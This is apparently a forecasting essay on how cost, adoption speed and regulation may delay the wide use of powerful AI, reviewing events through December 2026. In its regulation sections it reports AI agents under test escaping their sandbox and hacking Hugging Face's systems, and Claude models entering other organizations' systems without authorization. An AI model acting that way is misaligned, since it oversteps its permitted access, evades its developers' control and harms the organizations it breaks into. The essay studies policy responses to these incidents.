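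*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's paper and the main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the boldest users determine the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open a chatbot without asking anyone. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. A language model is easy to fit into existing work because people can instruct it much as they would an assistant. Second Thoughts adds that startups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules might outcompete more careful rivals.

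Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most of this use is mundane. An American Medical Association survey found that a majority of doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The gap between 12% and 76% shows how much the results of such surveys depend on their wording. The two sides may also be describing different kinds of work. A doctor who asks for a second opinion can catch a mistake before it hurts anyone, so expected liability is low and adoption can be quick. A system that treated patients by itself would have much higher liability costs.

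Another example gives some support to both sides. According to O'Reilly, Narayanan noted that about a year after reasoning models first appeared, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users used them on a given day. These models work through a problem before answering and can do things that others can't, so a useful capability went largely unused for a long time on a website that people already visited. But when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and use of reasoning models rose dramatically. The design change removed a barrier that might have looked like slow human habit.

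*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that effects that start gradually may not stay gradual, so a slow start doesn't show that AI will resemble earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, most likely if AI begins to improve itself repeatedly. AI Futures Project expected such self-improvement within two to ten years of its 2025 reply. It also argues that the adopters who matter most are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. A laboratory can use its own model as soon as the model works, so slow adoption by hospitals would do little to slow AI research.

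Slow adoption may also protect jobs better than it protects people from attack. The journalist Derek Thompson discussed the thesis in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he thought the US economy in the spring of 2026 still looked consistent with AI being a normal technology. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But he was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to change, though they think society can build adequate defenses.

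Neither side expects AI to go unused. Narayanan and Kapoor say that it won't become a niche product like cryptocurrency, and few people today live without electricity, even though it spread slowly. Their argument supports a forecast of slow deployment far better than it supports the skeptics' 20.4% probability of non-deployment in 2100.

### Self-driving cars

Technical problems, regulation and cost have all delayed self-driving cars. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected decades of failed predictions about them. In 1956, General Motors expected self-driving cars by 1976. The computer scientist Herbert Simon expected them by 1985, and one of Google's founders expected them by 2017. Almost every year from 2015 to 2022, Tesla's chief executive predicted that they were a year or two away.

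The main technical difficulty for self-driving cars was the wide variety of rare situations. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours, at almost no cost per game. A car has to learn to handle unusual events on real roads, where practice is slow and a mistake can kill someone. Companies spent about $100 billion on the problem in a decade, and many gave up. Uber left the field in 2020 and Lyft in 2021, and Argo AI closed in 2022. Self-driving startups lost 81% of their value in the two years to October 2022. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it was not obvious that AI drivers would match humans on cost and quality even by 2043.

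The robotaxi company Cruise shows how the three causes can make each other worse. In October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. California suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, saying the business would take too much time and money to expand.

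Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, kept going. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, eleven years after Google began the project. By the end of 2025, it was giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several US cities. Its service still excluded freeways when Second Thoughts reviewed the essay earlier that year, but Waymo began taking the public on them in November. Murphy and colleagues report that experts on FRI's panel expect self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030.

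This history is good evidence that expert enthusiasm and huge investment can't guarantee quick deployment, but weak evidence that a technology will never be deployed. Most of the companies that tried had given up by 2024, yet one success was enough to put the cars on the road. Cost would keep powerful AI out of wide use only if deployment stayed unprofitable for every capable developer.

At the end of 2025, self-driving cars worked well in a few cities but provided only a small share of all trips. If a survey in 1950 had asked about self-driving cars in 2025, "developed but not widely deployed" could have been the correct answer. The same might be true of powerful AI in 2100 if it arrives late in this century.

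AI Futures Project instead attributes the decades of delay in self-driving cars to how inefficiently AI learned from experience. Human teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and future AI systems may also learn faster. This is a fair objection to assuming that deployment will always take twenty years. But systems that learn quickly would still need licenses, vehicles and insurers.

### Adoption, forecasts and hardware

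Many people use AI, but most have used it for only a small part of their work. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, and it assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A later version of the research estimated 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024. In 2025, the median expert on FRI's panel expected generative AI to assist with about 18% of working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. The median expert gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%.

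A rise from 4.1%, the middle of the later range, to 18% in six years is growth of about 28% a year. If growth then slowed to 6% a year, AI would assist with every working hour by about 2060. AI use could therefore become widespread before 2100 even if adoption is slow. This is not a forecast of when powerful AI will be widely deployed, because asking a chatbot for help is very different from handing it the job.

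Experts disagree about slower-moving industries. A quarter of Murphy and colleagues' experts expected AI-discovered drugs to earn most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

In 2025, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute later repeated its question about AI's impact on society by 2040 and found that superforecasters had largely caught up by spring 2026. On the question's scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

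| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact by 2040, asked in 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| AI's impact by 2040, asked in 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year AI will do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task it will do with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

Before the survey closed, AI progress had nearly exceeded the forecasts in the table's last row. On May 8, with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos could do tasks that take a human expert 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public expected slower progress than either group of forecasters did, so the people whose caution might slow adoption may also be the most surprised by what AI can do.

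The institute's question about artificial general intelligence is the most useful here because its definition caps the price at five times the cost of human labor. The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance that such a system will arrive before 2100. Superforecasters typically expected it in 2047, three years earlier than experts did. These forecasts leave a combined chance of about 20% that nobody builds such a system, that it costs too much to run, or that a government keeps it off the market.

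The skeptics of 2023, most of whom were superforecasters, put the chance that powerful AI is never developed or goes largely unused at about 30%. The comparison is rough, because the people and definitions differ and a system could be on sale at four times the cost of a human but have few buyers. Still, it suggests that superforecasters in general now think cost and prohibition are less likely to hold back powerful AI than the 2023 skeptics did.

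Hardware could slow deployment even if demand is strong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out that the chip industry took years to end the car industry's shortage of fairly simple chips, even though billions of dollars in sales depended on it. The most advanced factories need machines that cost about $200 million each, and only about 150 of them existed by late 2022. But Nvidia was using only about 0.5% of the most advanced chip production, so in theory its output could grow about a hundredfold if factories made fewer chips for phones and laptops.

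Chip supply has since grown faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. They called growth of 50% a year in Nvidia's data-center revenue "blistering", but that revenue then rose from about $15 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to about $115 billion two years later, partly because prices rose. Electricity may be the next constraint. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' survey expects AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030, up from about 1%, and 12% by 2040. US generation averages about 500 gigawatts, so 7% is about 35 gigawatts, slightly more than California produces.

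Demand from data centers has also made memory chips scarce in 2026. The shortage raises the cost of computing and delays anyone who can't outbid the large AI companies, which suggests that deployment will take longer. But it exists because firms want to run more AI than suppliers can support, so it is also evidence that business interest remains strong.

### How long high costs can last

Suppose a new AI system costs R times as much as the work is worth, and its cost falls by a factor of f each year. The number of years until it becomes worth using is

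T = ln R / ln f

A system that costs a hundred times too much would become affordable in about 13 years if its cost halved every two years, and in 33 years if it halved every five. It would take only about four years if the cost fell to a third of its level each year, the rate of decline that Scher and colleagues cite for the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. A system that arrived in 2050 at a hundred times the acceptable cost would remain too expensive until 2100 only if its cost took more than seven and a half years to halve.

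Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimates also follow this pattern when the deadline is later. They put the chance of cheap enough computing at 16% by 2043 and 75% by 2100, and the chance of avoiding derailment by regulation at 70% and 90% for the same dates. They noted that a war or depression could stop AI development for decades and still leave enough time before 2100.

Their figures for 2100 could also support the skeptics. An 85% chance that the algorithms exist, multiplied by a 25% chance that computing still costs too much, gives about 21%. This is close to the skeptics' 20.4%, and it doesn't require agreement between governments or public alarm. By the same method, the chance that regulation blocks an AI that is otherwise ready and affordable is about 6%. But 21% is probably too high for the chance of non-deployment, because AI that cost more than $25 an hour could still be widely used for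 expensive work. The 25% also dates from 2023, before several years of falling prices.

Some costs of using AI may not fall as computing gets cheaper. Human supervisors become more expensive as wages rise, and courts can increase the damages for a mistake. In the tax example, if a law required a person to redo every return, supervision would cost as much as the work itself, and no improvement in the AI could make it worth using. Strict rules could keep powerful AI too expensive for as long as they lasted, much as such rules helped keep nuclear power too expensive.

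A forecast that relies on such rules depends both on cost and on legislators keeping the rules as AI becomes cheaper and more reliable and firms have more to gain from repeal. Without such rules, high costs are most likely to keep powerful AI out of wide use in 2100 if it arrives in the last decade or two of the century.

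## Forecasts of AI regulation and what has happened since

The 22 participants in the 2023 study made their forecasts when governments had hardly begun to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. By December 2026, their expectations could be compared with what had happened since, including several alarming incidents and the reactions to them.

### Forecasts made since 2023

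Forecasters have mostly thought a new federal AI law unlikely in any given year. In early December 2025, the consensus on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's platform was a 1% chance that the US government would enact a law substantively regulating AI before 2026. Only 25 days remained, so the forecast showed little more than that no bill was close to passing. In its *AI 2026 Preview* (2025), the policy consultancy Capstone also expected no federal AI regulation over the whole of 2026, because the Trump administration wanted to support the industry.

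Metaculus asked *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, and in the summer of 2026, 820 forecasters put the chance of this happening by the end of the year at 21%. President Trump had already signed an executive order on frontier models on June 2, so they evidently thought that an order with voluntary provisions didn't count. Octagon AI, which analyzes prediction markets, quotes a price equivalent to a 26% chance of AI regulation becoming US law by January 1, 2027. At that price, traders thought a law probably wouldn't pass, although Octagon AI describes them as expecting regulation.

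A low forecast for one year is compatible with a high forecast for the decade. If the chance of a federal AI safety law or order were 21% in every half-year from July 2026 to December 2030, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.79⁹, or about 88%. But the half-yearly chance is unlikely to stay constant. A new president takes office in January 2029, nearly two years before the one-hour question on US policies closes.

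In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance by 2030.

The panel seems to expect governments to act before a serious accident. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The experts thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, far below the 50% chance of a restricted release by 2030. This is in some tension with a view that Mengesha attributes to many researchers, that politicians will accept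 strict and costly rules only after a harmful incident or a near miss. But a near miss may be enough, and panelists who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had already arrived.

Panelists who expected a later date argued that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released the models, so the suspension did not resolve LEAP's question. But a restriction after release matters at least as much as one before it when forecasting whether powerful AI will be widely used.

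### Support for rules

Public support for AI rules can far exceed expectations that they will be adopted. EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*, an unsigned wiki page, cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 97% of respondents agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules and 69% thought the government was not doing enough. It also reports that 64% of Americans support a pause until developers prove AI safe. Yet the page puts the political feasibility of a pause at only 15–25%, citing industry opposition, and the chance of international coordination at 10–20%, citing competition between the United States and China. Both estimates are one writer's guesses.

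Surveys of specialists can mislead in the same way. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts in fields from AI safety to critical infrastructure about 27 possible measures. Three stood out as effective and technically feasible: incident reports and sharing of security information, outside audits before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. The experts judged whether the measures would work, not whether any government would adopt them. Two years later, no federal law required any of the three for frontier models in general.

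One reason for the difference is that people can favor a rule without caring much about it. Both groups in the 2023 study thought it very unlikely that even 15% of Americans would call AI the country's most important problem in 2030. Another is that elected officials may disagree with the public. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation even though some industry leaders have asked for it, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* Polls are therefore better evidence that a government could restrain AI without losing popularity than that it will choose to do so.

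### Where the 2030 questions stand

The policy questions in the 2023 study have several years left to run, and none of the government measures is in place yet.

| Event by 2030 | Closest development so far | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US government requires testing before deployment | Voluntary federal reviews, and a state audit law in Illinois | Has not happened |
| At least four (or five) of Muehlhauser's twelve US policies | Between one and three, depending on the reading | Has not happened |
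| Enforced six-month international pause | None | Has not happened |
| International safety body that includes the US and China | A bilateral dialogue and non-binding G20 principles | Has not happened |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | OpenAI's agents hacked another company | May have happened |

President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump later revoked, required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, as CGTN (2026) reports. The order did not clearly require companies to run any tests, so on a strict reading it might not have counted as a testing requirement.

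Under Trump's order of June 2, 2026, federal officials can examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees. According to Newsday (2026), Trump had postponed the signing less than two weeks earlier because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Concern about competition therefore delayed even a voluntary measure but did not prevent it.

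Voluntary testing has still become fairly common. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after a government review, according to Sentinel, a team that monitors global risks. Outsiders cannot easily tell how thorough these reviews are. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the government's confidential framework behind the June order.

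Some states have gone further. Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, whereas California and New York require only disclosure. A state law can't count toward a forecast about the US government, but it could have much the same effect as a federal law if developers follow one procedure nationwide. Courts could also strike it down: in December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, although State of AI notes that the order cannot invalidate a state law by itself.

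The prospects for an international pause look no better than they did in 2023. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of the US delegation's main speech in February. In September, all 20 members of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding set of principles for AI. A US law that would prohibit advanced AI systems was also proposed within 48 hours of the endorsement (Nair, 2026), but only its sponsors backed it.

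Existing international bodies lack either a necessary member or the necessary powers. The International AI Safety Report by Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) has an advisory panel with representatives from more than 30 countries and organizations, including China but not the United States. The dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September includes both countries but lacks the verification power that the 2023 question required. Chatham House finds that no multilateral institution has yet made substantial progress on governing AI.

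The question about disabling a power-seeking system may already have a positive answer. To qualify, a system that cost at least $10 million to develop must show one of the behaviors Rosenberg and colleagues listed, which include hacking, taking control of large amounts of computing power, and getting around developers' efforts to limit its activities. Its developer must also try to disable or destroy it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing showed at least one of these behaviors, hacking. A lenient judge might accept that OpenAI stopped the agents, while a strict one would require it to have withdrawn the underlying model. On the lenient reading, the concerned group's 30% was a much better forecast than the skeptics' 5%, but such a shutdown would involve little sacrifice.

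### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) wrote that the United States generally over-regulates, but that experts' fears of extremely bad outcomes justified ambitious AI rules. He was on Anthropic's board at the time and stressed that the opinions were his own. He warned that none of the ideas was detailed enough to implement immediately, so it is hard to judge whether the government has implemented them.

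| Idea | Apparent federal position, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Control exports of frontier models | No general rule, but one directive on two models |
| 2. Require security features on advanced chips | Not in force |
| 3. Track advanced chips and license large clusters | Not in force for clusters in the US |
| 4. Track frontier model development and require a license | Not in force |
| 5. Require strong information security for frontier models | Not in force |
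| 6. Require safety testing, some of it independent | Voluntary only |
| 7. Fund research on alignment, interpretability and evaluation | Partly in force |
| 8. Fund research on defensive information security | In force on a broad reading |
| 9. Protect safety cooperation from antitrust law | Not in force |
| 10. Require reports of AI incidents | State laws only |
| 11. Clarify developers' liability for harm | Bills only |
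| 12. Create ways to shut down large clusters quickly | Bills only |

The two ideas about funding research are the ones most plausibly in force. The National Science Foundation began funding work on the safety of machine learning systems in 2023, and the defense research agency DARPA ran a two-year competition to build AI that finds and repairs software flaws. Muehlhauser wanted the alignment money to go to carefully specified kinds of research, because badly targeted funding could do more to speed up AI than to make it safe. But he thought even very broad funding for information security would help.

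The export idea is a borderline case. Muehlhauser proposed export controls on every model above some threshold, such as the amount of computing that $1 billion could buy in 2023. The Biden administration issued a general control on the weights of the largest closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply. The June 2026 directive covered only two named models, but it restricted ordinary access as well as copies of the weights, which Muehlhauser had also suggested.

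A generous judge could therefore count three of the twelve, which is one short of the number in the ten-minute question and two short of that in the one-hour question. A strict judge might count only the research on information security. With four years left, the answer to either question could still be yes.

But a positive answer might not mean much restraint, because all twelve ideas count equally. Congress could reach five by funding both kinds of research, protecting safety cooperation from antitrust law, requiring incident reports and clarifying liability. None of these would directly stop anyone from building or using a powerful system. Licensing, chip tracking and emergency shutdown would restrain developers much more, and the government has adopted none of them. So the skeptics' 50% forecast on the one-hour question is compatible with very little restraint.

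### The break-in at Hugging Face

Agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and compromised Hugging Face's systems. LawAI describes a wave of similar announcements, in which Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also disclosed serious failures to contain agents. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

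These incidents resemble the warnings that the skeptics expected, because they were visible, came from systems too weak to threaten everyone, and were disclosed by the companies. A concerned reader could answer that several of the world's best-equipped organizations had failed at the basic task of containing a test. Mengesha, writing before the break-in, had noted that companies' safety policies lack agreed responses to ambiguous cases, such as a model that escapes but does not then improve itself. Mengesha suggested that companies, cloud providers and governments file their plans for such events in advance, so that they would not have to work out a joint response for the first time during a crisis.

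Members of Congress reacted to the hacks within weeks, proposing an "AI Kill Switch Act" by September 8, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). The White House launched an initiative called GOLD EAGLE in mid-July to coordinate work on cybersecurity flaws, but had narrowed the plan by early September.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The accord specifically covers models that hack or gain unintended access to other systems,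 as in the summer's incidents.

The accord came less than three months after the break-in, which is fast for regulation. It also involves some coordination, since rival companies took on the same commitments together and agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no common auditor or single testing method. A company could choose a lenient auditor, and nobody has the power to punish a company that breaks its commitments. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) sees this as a turn away from the June order, which at least gave government reviewers a role.

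The administration has followed up on the accord to some extent. In October, Trump created a task force on AI, which is due to report within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. El Cronista found nothing in the announcements that gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord. On December 3, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will only "aim to" have their board committees meet by then.

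California instead sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the state wins, other developers will have a financial reason to contain their agents better, without a new law from Congress. But a lawsuit can take years and may end in a settlement that sets no precedent.

### Bills before Congress

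Lawmakers have proposed many AI regulations. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) has a section on bills that would restrict AI developers and deployers. But few bills of any kind become law. Transformer covered a June proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan under the headline *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI by December, according to Transformer's later article *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies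 and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a rule that could keep a finished system out of use. The SAFE AI Act could slow development as well, but most of its measures would begin only 18 months after it passed, which means the middle of 2028 even if Congress enacted it in January 2027. That would be soon enough for the 2030 questions, but perhaps too late if an AI takeover came within three years, as Paul Christiano fears.

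The bills show that lawmakers are now considering much stronger restraints than they did in 2023. But Congress had passed none of the bills by early December, and the president, who has ruled out federal AI regulation, can veto any that pass.

### Which measures bind

| Measure | Who it covers | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal review before release, June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | No |
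| Export directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic | Yes |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | No |
| Illinois audit law | Developers of frontier models | Yes, once in force |
| California and New York disclosure laws | Developers of frontier models | Yes, once in force |
| Article 93 of the EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Yes |
| California's lawsuit | OpenAI | Only if the state wins or the parties settle |
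| Bills before Congress | Nobody yet | No |

The most forceful American measure was the export directive, which cut off a large group of users within days of the models' release. The government relied on its older export control powers, so it did not have to ask Congress for new ones. The skeptics could take the directive as evidence that a government will use whatever tools it has when a model alarms it. But because the directive applied only to foreign nationals, it fits just as well with a government that wants to keep a powerful technology for its own citizens, which is closer to racing than to restraint.

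The line between voluntary and binding measures is also less clear than the table suggests. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House influenced access to Mythos although it had no specific legal authority to block a model and no set thresholds for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused the White House's request, but that could have damaged an already difficult relationship. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

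Informal pressure can work faster than legislation, and it may explain why the government has been more active than forecasts about new laws implied. It is also easy to reverse, because a president can stop asking companies to hold back models. Companies also have little basis for predicting what the next request will be.

The law is stronger in Europe. Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and LEAP panelists named it as the earliest plausible trigger for a restricted release because it was due to take effect in August 2026. Using it would require money and political will. Chatham House notes that the act came with only €1 billion for enforcement and implementation, compared with industry estimates of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 alone. It also describes the EU as retreating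 from safety toward competitiveness, partly because it fears an American backlash.

European rules may already affect deployment in a milder way. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and examines how far regulation was responsible for late or missing releases there. Companies also delay launches for commercial or technical reasons, so a late release doesn't by itself show that regulation caused the delay. A model that is unavailable in Europe may still be widely used elsewhere.

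### Restraint by companies

The clearest case of a company holding back a finished model came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. They were to use its exceptional hacking ability to find and fix flaws in their own software. On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The company said safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

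Anthropic gave up about two months of sales to the general public, although no law required it to. That is good evidence that competition doesn't always force a company to release its best system at once. The delay also gave defenders time to repair software before attackers could use such a model. But the restriction ended in a wide release with safeguards. People who expect safety work but consider non-deployment very unlikely would have predicted that outcome.

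Mengesha found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all firmly commit in their safety policies not to deploy a model, or to stop deploying it, if the required safeguards are missing. The Mythos case suggests that such commitments can affect what a company does. But these policies only delay release until the safeguards are in place, so their effect should fade as the safeguards improve or the company becomes more confident in them.

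In June, Anthropic also called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause work on frontier AI, Transformer reports. In November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

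The estimate makes more sense given that researchers can keep working during the delay and use better methods when training starts, and that other companies do not stop. As an invented example, suppose that a six-week pause in training sets Anthropic back by two weeks, and that Anthropic would otherwise have had a 20% chance of being the first to build a dangerous system. If each rival's timetable stays the same, the average delay to the first dangerous system is at most 0.2 × 14 days, or 2.8 days. The AI Futures Project used its own model, but this example shows how a substantial setback for one company can have little effect on the whole field.

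In the same example, if all the leading developers lost two weeks, the first dangerous system would arrive two weeks later. The value of Anthropic's delay therefore depends mostly on whether others copy it. An optimist can see the delay as the kind of visible sacrifice that builds trust in an assurance game. A pessimist can answer that a company in the lead can wait six weeks and stay ahead, and that only a much longer delay would test whether Anthropic would rather fall behind than race.

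### What the record does for each side

The absence of a federal testing rule so far modestly favors the skeptics' forecast of 10% over the concerned group's 80%. If each group thought the chance of such a rule was the same in every month from June 2023 to the end of 2030, the concerned group's forecast implied a 48% chance of reaching December 2026 without one and the skeptics' forecast implied 95%, about twice as high. With no other evidence, someone who started at 80% should now put the chance of a rule by the end of 2030 at about 58%, and someone who started at 10% should put it at between 5% and 6%.

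The ten-minute question about Muehlhauser's policies also favors the skeptics, but less strongly. On the same assumption, the chance of getting this far without four of them was about 62% under the concerned group's forecasts and 93% under the skeptics'. The one-hour question slightly favors the concerned group, by 81% to 73%, because the skeptics thought five policies more likely than the concerned group did. The question about an enforced pause has hardly separated the groups so far, at 98% for the concerned group and 99% for the skeptics.

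The skeptics have so far made the better forecast on testing, which the concerned group expected the federal government to require. But the skeptics' case against catastrophe depends on society responding well to danger. If federal rules continue not to appear, their forecast will have been right, but one of their reasons for optimism will be weaker. The lack of rules would also support the concerned group's broader fear that the response will be inadequate, even though that group's policy forecast will have been wrong.

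Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much the concerned group would expect to learn from each question if the skeptics' probabilities were right. For both questions about Muehlhauser's list, this was about twice as much as under the group's own probabilities. The concerned participants may therefore have underestimated how much the policy record should change their minds.

Skeptics can fairly reply that the danger so far has been small and that the response has grown with it. In 2023, no state required outside audits and no company had promised the president it would hire an auditor. By the end of 2026, both had happened, the government was examining models before release, and Anthropic had postponed a training run, all without a disaster to prompt them. Riley expected regulation to arrive years after the first problems. That still holds for binding federal law, but it was too pessimistic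 about states and voluntary commitments.

The concerned group can point out that most of these steps required little sacrifice from the companies. The larger sacrifices, Anthropic's restricted release and its delay, came from a company unusually worried about AI and lasted weeks or months. A better test of restraint would be a government, or a group of rivals, holding back a model that its developer badly wanted to sell and that competitors were close to matching. No clear case of this had occurred by December 2026.
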